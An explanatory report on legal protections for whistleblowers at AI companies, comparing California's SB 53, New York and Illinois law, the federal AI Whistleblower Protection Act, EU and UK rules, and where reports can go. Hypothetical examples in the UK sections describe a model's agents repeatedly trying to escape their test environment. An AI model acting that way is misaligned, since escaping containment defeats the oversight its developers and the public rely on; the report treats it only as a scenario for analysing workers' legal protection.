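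An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She only has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. If a judge thinks it 60 percent likely that an employee's report contributed to her dismissal, and also 60 percent likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway, she wins because 60 percent does not meet the company's higher standard.

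A whistleblower can also ask for a temporary order, for example to keep her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

### Reports of lawbreaking, and the argument over SB 53

SB 53 leaves California's existing general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fully in force. That law covers employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law and who report it to a government agency, a manager, a colleague with power to correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry. It doesn't cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law.

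SB 53 also made section 1102.5 more useful by making several kinds of corporate conduct illegal, so any employee can report them under that section. LawAI's examples include making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to follow the company's published safety framework, and failing to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A product engineer with no safety duties could therefore report that a system card is false, even though section 1107.1 would not protect him for reporting the underlying danger.

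For example, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. An OpenAI employee who agreed with the Midas Project could have reported her concern to the attorney general. Several informed outsiders read the framework the same way, so she would have had a good argument that her belief was reasonable. A later ruling in OpenAI's favour would not necessarily have removed her protection.

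Critics say that the new protection is too narrow. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had reduced the number of people covered and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on severe risks. SB 53 covers neither group, although AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in tests. It also gives independent evaluators no protection when they report a danger or help a state investigation. Unlike EU law, SB 53's own provisions leave out the whistleblower's relatives, and LawAI notes that couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

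LawAI also objects to the threshold for harm. A danger to 49 people does not qualify, nor does a model that contributes to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person orders a model to carry out does not qualify either, whatever its scale. California's labour commissioner can impose a penalty of at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Other breaches of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million.

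LawAI also gives the main arguments for the law. The employees who handle severe risks are best able to judge them, so limiting protection to these employees should produce better-informed reports. Before SB 53, California did not protect anyone who reported a danger that broke no law, and now it protects at least the staff closest to the most serious dangers. All other employees can still report lawbreaking under section 1102.5. A dismissed employee can also sue for damages, so the company risks more than the small penalty.

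The defence works best when a danger also involves a broken promise, as in the hypothetical case of the missing test. It works less well for failures that the framework never mentions. Many frameworks are also worded vaguely, which makes them hard for outsiders to check and leaves a product engineer fewer breaches to report. Letting every employee report a specific and substantial danger, as New York already does, would fix this.

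### New York and Illinois

New York's Labor Law 740 covers employees, former employees and people who work as independent contractors. It protects workers who report, or threaten to report, a practice they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that a serious danger to a single person can be enough. Workers may report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes lawmakers, courts, regulators and the police. Before going to a public body, they must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer, except in cases such as an imminent danger or a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence.

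A worker who wins under section 740 can get her job back with lost pay, and punitive damages if the retaliation was malicious or wilful. The law applies to every industry, so it covers the New York offices of AI companies. The state's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, section 740 will protect an employee who reports a developer she reasonably believes has broken that law.

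Illinois also has a frontier safety law. Its general Whistleblower Act, broadened as of 2025, protects employees who in good faith report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Both states' general laws therefore offer more protection than California's AI law to employees without safety duties.

A federal law could change these protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on a House draft that would override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two authors, said the draft would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Section 1102.5 and section 740 are general employment laws and would probably survive. But if SB 53's transparency rules had no force, an employee in California could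 no longer report a breach of them, and her protection would depend on what the federal rules required instead.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal on AI whistleblowers is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists a companion bill introduced in the House the same day, with one Republican and six Democratic cosponsors.

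The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It would apply to any employer engaged in commerce, with no computation or revenue threshold, so a hospital that uses diagnostic software would have the same duties as OpenAI. Its definition of AI is very broad but excludes common products that happen to contain AI, such as word processors.

The bill would protect workers who report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An "AI violation" is either an AI-related breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The worker would need a reasonable belief that the problem exists, and could report it to a regulator, law enforcement, any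 member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to address it. The bill would also protect people who testify or help in an investigation.

The wording on dangers covers a company's failure to respond to them. An employee's first warning to her manager could therefore fall outside the literal text, because the company has not yet failed to respond, although a court might well read the text more generously. A breach of SB 53 would not count as a breach of federal law, so an employee would have to present it as a failure to deal with a danger.

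Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the US Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The text published by the US Senate allows her to file that lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after she learned the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. But the initial complaint follows the procedure Congress designed for airline workers, which has a deadline of only 90 days. A worker who relied on the longer limits and waited a year to complain could therefore lose her right to sue.

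The airline procedure also sets the burdens of proof, which closely resemble SB 53's. A worker who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require private arbitration before she seeks relief. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the programme that pays people who report securities fraud.

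In June 2025, 22 groups wrote in support of S. 1792 to Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. By the autumn of 2026 the committee had still not sent the bill to the full Senate. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which needs no committee vote but fails if a single senator objects. Earlier that month, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul had blocked a bill this way that would have required an emergency off switch in advanced AI systems. He argued that it could cover too much ordinary software. S. 1792 also covers many companies besides frontier developers, but it would not require any of them to change a product.

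Grassley's attempt probably failed. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November, which would be odd if the Senate had just passed it. In October the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for the bill, described it as "pending house approval", which could suggest that the Senate had passed it. But the phrase may refer to the House's own version, and it is weak evidence of a vote that Grassley would have had good reason to announce.

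The bill will lapse if it does not pass by the end of this Congress. National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026) reported that Congress had returned for a final three weeks of work. If the bill lapses, supporters would have to reintroduce it in a Congress with different leaders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Cassidy lost his primary election and will not return, and that Democrats will hold the Senate by at least 56 seats to 44 and have a large majority in the House. Since Democrats and Republicans introduced the bill together, the change of majority should not harm its chances much.

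### Confidentiality agreements, shares and visas

Nearly everyone who works at an AI company signs a confidentiality agreement. A company in California cannot use one to prevent a report that section 1107.1 or 1102.5 protects, but an agreement can still silence people who don't know this or can't afford to test it. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, argues that the restrictive agreements AI companies reportedly use discourage current and former staff from approaching the government.

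The best-developed federal rule on such agreements comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments. Its Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to interfere with a person's contact with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015 against the engineering company KBR, which had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without permission from its lawyers. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the warning had stopped. In 2023 the SEC also fined a privately owned company, Monolith Resources, for requiring departing staff to give up any reward for reporting. The rule can therefore apply to AI companies that are not publicly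 traded.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had required staff to give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. In a letter, they asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements and fine the company for each improper one. OpenAI responded that its policy preserved the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements a few weeks later. The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the complaint. If the terms were as the whistleblowers described them, they would be hard to reconcile with Rule 21F-17. A company can be liable under that rule even if it never enforced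 the agreement.

The rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. A dangerous model does not in itself breach that law, but misleading investors about the danger could. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists marketing and soliciting investors among the activities in which a publicly traded or SEC-registered AI company might commit a breach that its staff could report. The Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the rule, lets staff who report such breaches sue over retaliation. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that they must have reported to the SEC before the retaliation, so an employee who tells only her manager has no claim under that Act. A separate federal immunity can protect people who give trade secrets to officials in confidence.

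Employees who face retaliation often lose more in shares than in salary. Kokotajlo risked losing shares he had already earned when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, but a dismissed employee usually also loses the shares she would have earned by staying. Staff at a privately owned company can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so it could punish a critic by excluding her. S. 1792 forbids discrimination in "post-employment" terms, which might cover such an exclusion.

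Suppose an engineer earning $300,000 a year is dismissed for making a protected report, loses $2 million in unvested shares, and wins her case after 18 months. Double back pay under the federal bill would come to $900,000 if it counted only her salary. She would have to recover the value of the shares as compensation, and the two sides would probably argue over what they were worth.

Depending on an employer for a visa can make even a strong legal claim hard to use. Many AI researchers work in the United States on H-1B visas, which require an employer's sponsorship. A worker who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. Under S. 1792, she could not go to court until the Department of Labor had spent 180 days on her complaint, so she might win her job back months after leaving the country. A temporary order under SB 53 could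 come in time, but only if she found a lawyer and persuaded a judge within weeks.

"Duty speech" is a report that someone makes as part of her job. In Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect statements that public employees make as part of their official duties. The decision matters little at private companies, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. But a court applying a whistleblower statute might likewise deny protection to a safety researcher who reports a failed test, on the grounds that she is only doing her job. According to a press release published by Capitol Releases, under the whistleblower law for federal employees, some who report problems as part of their duties have had to meet a higher standard of proof than other government whistleblowers, and Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed a bill to end the difference.

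Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 both protect reports whether or not making them is part of the employee's job. Section 1107.1 has no such wording, but excluding reports made as part of the job would make little sense there, since the section protects only people whose job is to deal with these risks. S. 1792 also lacks this wording, and its sponsors could remove the doubt by copying New York's.

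### Four people, one failed test

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons. An internal test shows that its new model gives such help, but the company releases it anyway and reports in the system card that it passed. Four people find out. A safety researcher, a product engineer and an outside evaluator, who is a self-employed contractor, each report this to the attorney general of the state where they work. A former employee tells a reporter. The third column shows their legal position if they worked in New York, and the last column shows what would change if S. 1792 became law.

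| Person | California, sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 | New York, section 740 | If S. 1792 passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protected for reporting the danger and the false card | Protected, normally after trying to tell the company first | Protected |
| Product engineer | Protected for reporting the false card; probably not for reporting the danger alone | Protected, on the same condition | Protected |
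| Outside evaluator | Not protected, unless a court decides that the contractor is really an employee | Probably protected, on the same condition | Protected |
| Former employee who tells a reporter | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The product engineer's legal protection can depend on what his report alleges. Section 1102.5 applies if he says that the system card is false and that the company broke its own framework. If he says only that the model is dangerous, the company can argue that he is not a covered employee and has alleged no breach of law.

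An evaluator's legal position depends on who employs her. If she works for a testing company or nonprofit, none of these laws clearly stops the AI company from ending its contract with that organisation. Her colleagues could therefore lose access to the next model if she reports the AI company, which puts pressure on her to stay silent.

The former employee is not protected because she went to a reporter. New York's law and the federal bill would have covered her if she had taken the same information to a regulator, though section 1107.1 does not mention former staff. Talking to a reporter is not in itself a crime, but the company could sue her for breach of contract if she revealed confidential information. A researcher who gave internal material to an outside safety organisation would have much the same problem, because none of these laws lists such an organisation among the permitted recipients.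 This is relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October, whatever they actually did.

### The OpenAI executive dismissed in January 2026

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch that she considered risky and raising concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal, which reported the dismissal, identified the product as ChatGPT's planned "adult mode". OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. She denies having discriminated against anyone.

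Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to expand its proposals, treat the case as part of a pattern of retaliation but acknowledge that a retaliatory motive is almost impossible to prove. Their article contains no evidence about the discrimination complaint, such as who made it or when, so an outsider cannot tell which account is right.

The executive would first have to show that her objections were legally protected. She raised them inside the company, and section 1102.5 allows reports to go to a manager with authority over the employee. But it covers only reports of lawbreaking, and a warning that a product may harm children is not necessarily an allegation that it breaks the law. Section 1107.1 would probably not help her, because the danger she described does not resemble a weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. If she was objecting to the company's judgment and not to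 a violation of law, neither section would apply, and OpenAI would not have to meet the high standard of proof.

If her objections were protected, their timing would help her. California presumes retaliation in many cases where an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of protected activity, though the employer can rebut this. But timing is weaker evidence when an employee's job is to raise concerns. A safety executive who objects to something every month will have objected in the weeks before any dismissal, even one for misconduct.

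The company would then have to show that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge would ask whether the discrimination complaint came before or after her objections, whether the people who decided her case knew about those objections, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives for similar conduct. The company holds nearly all of that evidence, and some of it concerns a male employee who may have a legitimate claim to privacy. Both accounts could also be partly true if managers who were tired of her objections pursued a real complaint harder than they would have against somebody else. In that case the law would protect her unless OpenAI could prove that the same conduct would have led it to dismiss an executive who had raised no objections.

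## Whistleblower protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

If an employee in Berlin reports a breach of EU law and then loses her job, the court presumes that her employer retaliated, and the employer has to show otherwise. California's similar presumption covers at most the first 90 days after a report. The German rule implements the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, so she would sue under German law. The United Kingdom left the EU before the December 2021 deadline for passing those laws and relies on a statute from 1998.

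### How the Directive works

The Directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed people, shareholders, directors, volunteers, unpaid trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. Former staff keep their protection, and job applicants have it for anything they learn during recruitment. Protection also extends to people who help with a report, to relatives and colleagues whom an employer might punish in the whistleblower's place, and to organisations that the whistleblower owns or works for. An outside evaluator is therefore much safer in the EU than in California. Cancelling a contract for services counts as retaliation, so a developer could not lawfully drop a testing firm because one of its staff had reported a breach.

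A whistleblower's report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the listed areas, which include product safety, public health, consumer protection, privacy and the security of computer networks. Conduct that complies with a rule's wording but defeats its purpose also counts as a breach. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, and she may report suspicions about a breach that is "very likely to occur". Member states must penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods.

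A whistleblower in the European Union can report to her company or to an authority designated by her government, in either order. Governments must encourage employees to report internally first if the company can fix the problem and they see no risk of retaliation, but an employee who goes straight to the authority is still protected. Every company with 50 or more workers must run a reporting channel. It must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of doing so, tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do. The company may answer that it investigated and found nothing. Public authorities have the same deadlines, but they can take six months to respond in justified cases.

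Under the EU Directive, a whistleblower who alleges retaliation has to show only that she made a report and then suffered harm, such as a dismissal, a bad reference or a missed promotion. The employer must then prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Suppose an engineer misses a promotion eight months after making a report and has no email connecting the two. Under California's SB 53 she would have to prove the connection herself, whereas in the EU the company would have to justify its decision. But the Directive sets no special standard for the company's proof, so in some countries a company might win with evidence that would fall short in California.

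No contract can take these rights away. A whistleblower who reasonably believes that she must disclose a confidential document to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking her confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret. She remains liable if she committed a separate crime to get the document, such as breaking into a colleague's account. The Directive also does not change the rules on classified information, which could matter to staff who work on defence contracts.

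### Going public under Article 15

The Directive protects a whistleblower who tells the press or the public in three situations:

1. She has already reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action before the deadline.
2. She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because it risks irreversible damage.
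3. She has reasonable grounds to believe that a report to the authority would bring retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is itself involved.

Koivula and Koch wrote a guide for AI staff on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. They describe an unanswered report made "internally or externally" as enough to protect a later public disclosure. The Directive is stricter, since an unanswered report to the company alone does not qualify. Koivula and Koch add that many member states have restricted public disclosure further, so it is often a last resort.

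An employee can wait most of a year before she can safely speak to a reporter. If she reports to her company on 1 March, she should have an acknowledgement by 8 March and an answer by 8 June. If she then goes to the authority, it has until about 8 September to respond, or 8 December in a complicated case. The model she was worried about could be out of date by then, since OpenAI took seven months in 2026 to go from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra. She can save three months by reporting straight to the authority.

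The emergency rule is faster and covers the risk of irreversible damage, which many AI researchers fear, but it still requires a breach. Article 15 therefore does not protect a researcher who sincerely expects a catastrophe next week if the employer has complied with every rule.

### Article 87 and the 2026 Omnibus

The Directive's list of areas does not mention AI, but Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act and to the people who make them (law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The article took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission had warned that until then, staff who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act would have no legal protection from retaliation (quoted in Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*). It also said that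 some AI matters might already fall under areas the Directive covers, such as product safety or privacy (Law Society Gazette, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025).

The EU then amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95, so Article 87 is unchanged, as is the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did postpone the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An employee who reports today that such a system falls short of those duties may be describing something that is not yet a breach. The Omnibus did not delay frontier developers' duties as makers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August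 2025, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

National law is a bigger difficulty. Koivula and Koch write that every member state had passed a whistleblower law by July 2025, but that the Commission had found in 2024 that several of these laws needed improvement in the breaches they covered and in their protection against retaliation. The member states had also not yet added the AI Act to these laws. Article 87 is part of a regulation, which binds companies directly, but its content comes from a directive, which mostly works through national statutes. If a national statute lists the EU laws it covers and omits the AI Act, a court would have to decide whether Article 87 fills the gap, and an employee who reported before then could not be sure of protection.

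### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to the companies it supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the tool accepts reports on subjects that include banned practices, transparency and the duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

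A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous receives access to a secure inbox, where the AI Office leaves questions and progress updates and the whistleblower can reply without revealing who they are. According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether the matter falls to it, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. By contrast, people who use the AI Office's separate complaints tool must give their names.

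The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, says in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that three dedicated staff receive all the reports, and that the office needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying details with a third party. AIWI calls the reporting tool the first of its kind in the world, but it advised on the tool's policies, so its praise is not independent. It also concedes that it cannot verify the protections in practice and that enforcement is unproven.

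The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page promises confidentiality but does not mention retaliation. The tool cannot fully protect anonymity, because the contents of a report can help identify its author. If only five people saw a test result, a report that quotes it narrows the search to those five. AIWI notes that the AI Office pays no rewards, unlike the American programme for securities fraud. People outside the EU may use the tool, but the Directive protects them only if EU law governs their employment contract.

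The tool also accepts reports from people the law does not protect, which is a more serious problem. When the tool launched, the AI Office welcomed information about possible breaches and also about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Directive protects only people who report breaches. An employee could therefore report a danger that breaks no rule and have no protection under the Directive if her employer identified her.

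Neither the Commission's page nor the coverage of the launch gives any figures on the tool's use. Under the Directive, member states are to send the Commission yearly counts of the reports their own authorities receive, if they have such counts, but this does not apply to the AI Office. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many reports the tool has received or whether any led to an investigation.

### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

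The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to British employment law. It covers "workers", which includes employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work themselves. It generally excludes volunteers, job applicants and people genuinely in business on their own account, all of whom the Directive covers.

A qualifying disclosure is one that gives information which the worker reasonably believes to be in the public interest and to show at least one of these:

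- a crime
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- the concealment of any of these

The problem may be past, present or likely, and may arise in any country. A worker in London can therefore report that her employer's American parent has broken SB 53. She can also report a danger that breaks no law, so the Act offers broader protection than SB 53 or the Directive to anyone outside a safety team. The Court of Appeal confirmed in Babula v Waltham Forest College (2007) that a report can qualify even if the worker turns out to be wrong, so long as her belief was reasonable. Tribunals expect facts, so "Management is reckless" would probably fail, whereas "the agent left its test environment on Tuesday and nobody told the security team" would probably pass.

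The Act sets stricter conditions the further a disclosure goes from the employer. A worker who tells her employer, or a lawyer she is asking for advice, needs only a qualifying disclosure. She can also go to a "prescribed person", one of the regulators and other bodies on an official list, if she reasonably believes that the matter is within that body's remit and that her information is substantially true.

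UK law protects a worker who tells the press only if she believes the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably. She must also meet one of three conditions: she has already told her employer or a prescribed person; she reasonably believes her employer will punish her if she does; or no prescribed person exists and she reasonably believes her employer would hide or destroy the evidence. These three conditions don't apply if the failure is "exceptionally serious", but the tribunal must still find that she acted reasonably and will consider whom she told. Any contract term that forbids a protected disclosure is void.

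A worker who is penalised for making a protected disclosure can go to an employment tribunal, which can award unlimited compensation. A dismissed employee who applies within seven days can ask the tribunal to order that her pay continue until the full hearing. But dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the main reason for it. An employer that was irritated by a report can therefore win if it had a stronger, genuine complaint about the employee's work, whereas a Californian employer might lose on the same facts. An employee with short service usually has to prove the reason herself, without the presumption that would help her in Germany.

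No body on the list is clearly the right place to report concerns about frontier AI. The Information Commissioner's Office takes reports about misuse of personal data, Ofcom about online safety, and the Competition and Markets Authority about companies that mislead consumers. The Health and Safety Executive's remit includes dangers to the public from people's work, which on a literal reading could cover training a dangerous model. But local councils usually enforce health and safety law in offices, so a researcher might have to report a risk of losing control of an AI system to council officers who also carry out food hygiene inspections. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for matters that another listed body covers.

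The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release, and its staff would understand a whistleblower's report about one. But the Institute is a research body without a regulator's powers, and at the end of 2025 it was not on the UK's list of prescribed persons for whistleblowing.

### Attempts at reform in the UK

The Employment Rights Act 2025 explicitly added sexual harassment to the subjects of a qualifying disclosure from April 2026. It also provides for extending the time limit for most tribunal claims from three months to six. Neither change is about AI. The government began a wider review of the whistleblowing rules in 2023, but it had not produced a replacement for the 1998 Act by the time Parliament passed the 2025 Act. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a bill in 2022 that would have repealed the 1998 Act and set up an Office of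 the Whistleblower to receive reports and protect whistleblowers, but it did not become law.

The most useful change for AI staff would be to add the AI Security Institute to the list of prescribed persons, which ministers can do by order, without a new Act. A researcher could then report to people who understand the subject without passing the tests that apply to disclosures to the press. But the Institute relies heavily on developers' cooperation to see their unreleased models, and a company might share less with testers who also collected accusations from its staff. A separate unit for reports, closed to the Institute's testers, would reduce that risk, though companies might not trust the separation.

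### A researcher in London

Suppose Ruth Tierney works in the London office of an American AI company. She believes one of its unreleased models is dangerous because the model's agents kept trying to escape their test environment. She knows of no law the company has broken.

Ruth starts in a good position under British law. She is a worker, her employer's nationality makes no difference, and a danger to health or safety qualifies even if no legal obligation has been breached. The company's best argument would be about the word "likely", which the Employment Appeal Tribunal read as "more probable than not" in Kraus v Penna, a case about a future breach of a legal obligation. If Ruth puts the chance of serious harm at 10 percent, the company can say that she does not believe harm is likely. She can answer that the Act asks whether someone's safety is likely to be endangered, and that people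 who face a 10 percent chance of serious harm are already in danger. Her argument seems stronger, but no tribunal is known to have applied the test to a frontier model.

If she tells her manager, the Act therefore probably protects her. Her protection is weaker if she reports outside the company. The local council might count as a prescribed person, but she would have to reasonably believe that the matter was within its remit. If she goes to the AI Security Institute, she has to pass the same tests as for a disclosure to a newspaper. She would have a fair chance of passing them if she had told the company first, because a tribunal should find a confidential report to government experts more reasonable than going to the press.

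She could also use the AI Office's tool from London, since the company's models are sold in the EU. The Directive would not protect her, because English law governs her contract. Under the British Act, a report to the AI Office would have to meet the same tests as a disclosure to the press, so her main protection would be anonymity.

A colleague in the company's Berlin office who knew the same facts could invoke the Directive, but would struggle to name a breach. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market (Article 2(8), as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory). Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether the Directive protects people who report risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. If the company were about to release the model in Europe without assessing the danger, she could argue that a breach was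 very likely to occur. If it planned to keep the model in-house, she would need narrower arguments. For example, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that reaches the open internet is arguably operating in such conditions, although the company would reply that it never intended such a test.

German law would not give her much more protection, because it ties protection to breaches of law. A colleague in Paris would have more, because French law also protects people who report a threat to the general interest, even if no one has broken a rule. The Directive lets member states go further than its minimum in this way.

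## Where a report can go, and what follows

A legally protected whistleblower still has to find someone who can act on the danger. If Ruth Tierney tells her manager in London, the law probably protects her, but the manager may have no power to delay the model. A newspaper story might delay it within days, but Ruth might lose her job and have no legal claim to get it back. The table compares the main recipients of reports from people who work at AI companies.

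| Recipient | Who may use it | Anonymity | What the recipient can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or company hotline | Staff, and contractors at some companies | None with a manager; many hotlines accept anonymous reports | Fix the problem, or tell someone who can | The people responsible find out, and the company punishes her |
| Board | Anyone who can reach a director, though few companies offer a formal route | Only if the route allows it | Overrule the chief executive | Directors depend on executives for their information |
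| Lawyer | Anyone who can pay or find free help | Strong, because lawyers must keep clients' secrets | Advise her and deliver the report for her | The lawyer knows employment law but not AI |
| Support group | Anyone | Usually offered | Find her a lawyer, money or an expert | A court may be able to obtain what she told the group |
| Regulator | Anyone, though the law mostly protects workers | Often offered | Demand documents, investigate, fine | The danger breaks no law, or nobody in the office understands it |
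| Legislator | Anyone | By arrangement with the office | Question the company in public, hold hearings, change the law | The legislator cannot order the company to do anything |
| Journalist | Anyone | By agreement, though a document can identify her | Publish | The law usually does not protect her, and she cannot take the story back |

### How thirty whistleblowers reported

Few whistleblowers report to only one recipient. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined what 30 whistleblowers did. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American support group. They usually spent one and a half to three hours researching each case. The cases span 15 industries and date from 1978 to 2020, before today's frontier models.

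Fifteen of the 30 reported first to someone inside the organisation and 15 to someone outside. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone outside. At least 17 people (57 percent) suffered retaliation, and unclear evidence on a few others means the share could be as high as 67 percent. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unfair dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent. Only four people (13 percent) are known to have sought anonymity. All four got it, but two later lost it.

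These figures come from people who became famous. Someone who tells a manager about a faulty procedure and sees it fixed seldom gets a Wikipedia entry, so ordinary whistleblowers probably face retaliation less often and stay anonymous more often. The sample also leaves out people who kept quiet and people whose reports achieved nothing. It is so small that, even if it were random, 17 of 30 people suffering retaliation would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 73 percent. The shift from internal to external reporting is better supported, because an earlier study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same pattern, and Beri and Baker say that study does not share the bias toward famous cases.

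At least 40 percent of the 30 had doubted that anyone would act on their report, a doubt that legal protection does not address. About as many had feared retaliation.

### Company channels and the board

Telling the company first has a practical advantage because only the company can stop a release the same afternoon. According to the SEC's 2021 report, three-quarters of the people who received its awards had first raised the matter with their employer. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the main page of a campaign for published whistleblowing policies, cites that figure.

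AIWI launched the campaign in July 2025 with more than 30 organisations and experts, including Transparency International and the Midas Project. The campaign rates companies' openness on three levels. At Level 0, a company says it has a policy and gives a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to see whom it protects, who investigates and how long that takes. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received and how many of those who made them have since left. The levels measure only openness, so a company could reach Level 1 with a bad policy.

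AIWI's campaign table places only OpenAI at Level 1 and no company at Level 2. It does not reflect Anthropic's publication of part of its policy in December 2025. Posts by AIWI from December 2025 and January 2026 give a more current picture:

| Company | Has it published its whistleblowing policy? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024, with a longer version in January 2026 |
| Anthropic | In part, since December 2025 |
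| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Not by late January 2026 |
| Mistral | Not by December 2025, or only in fragments |

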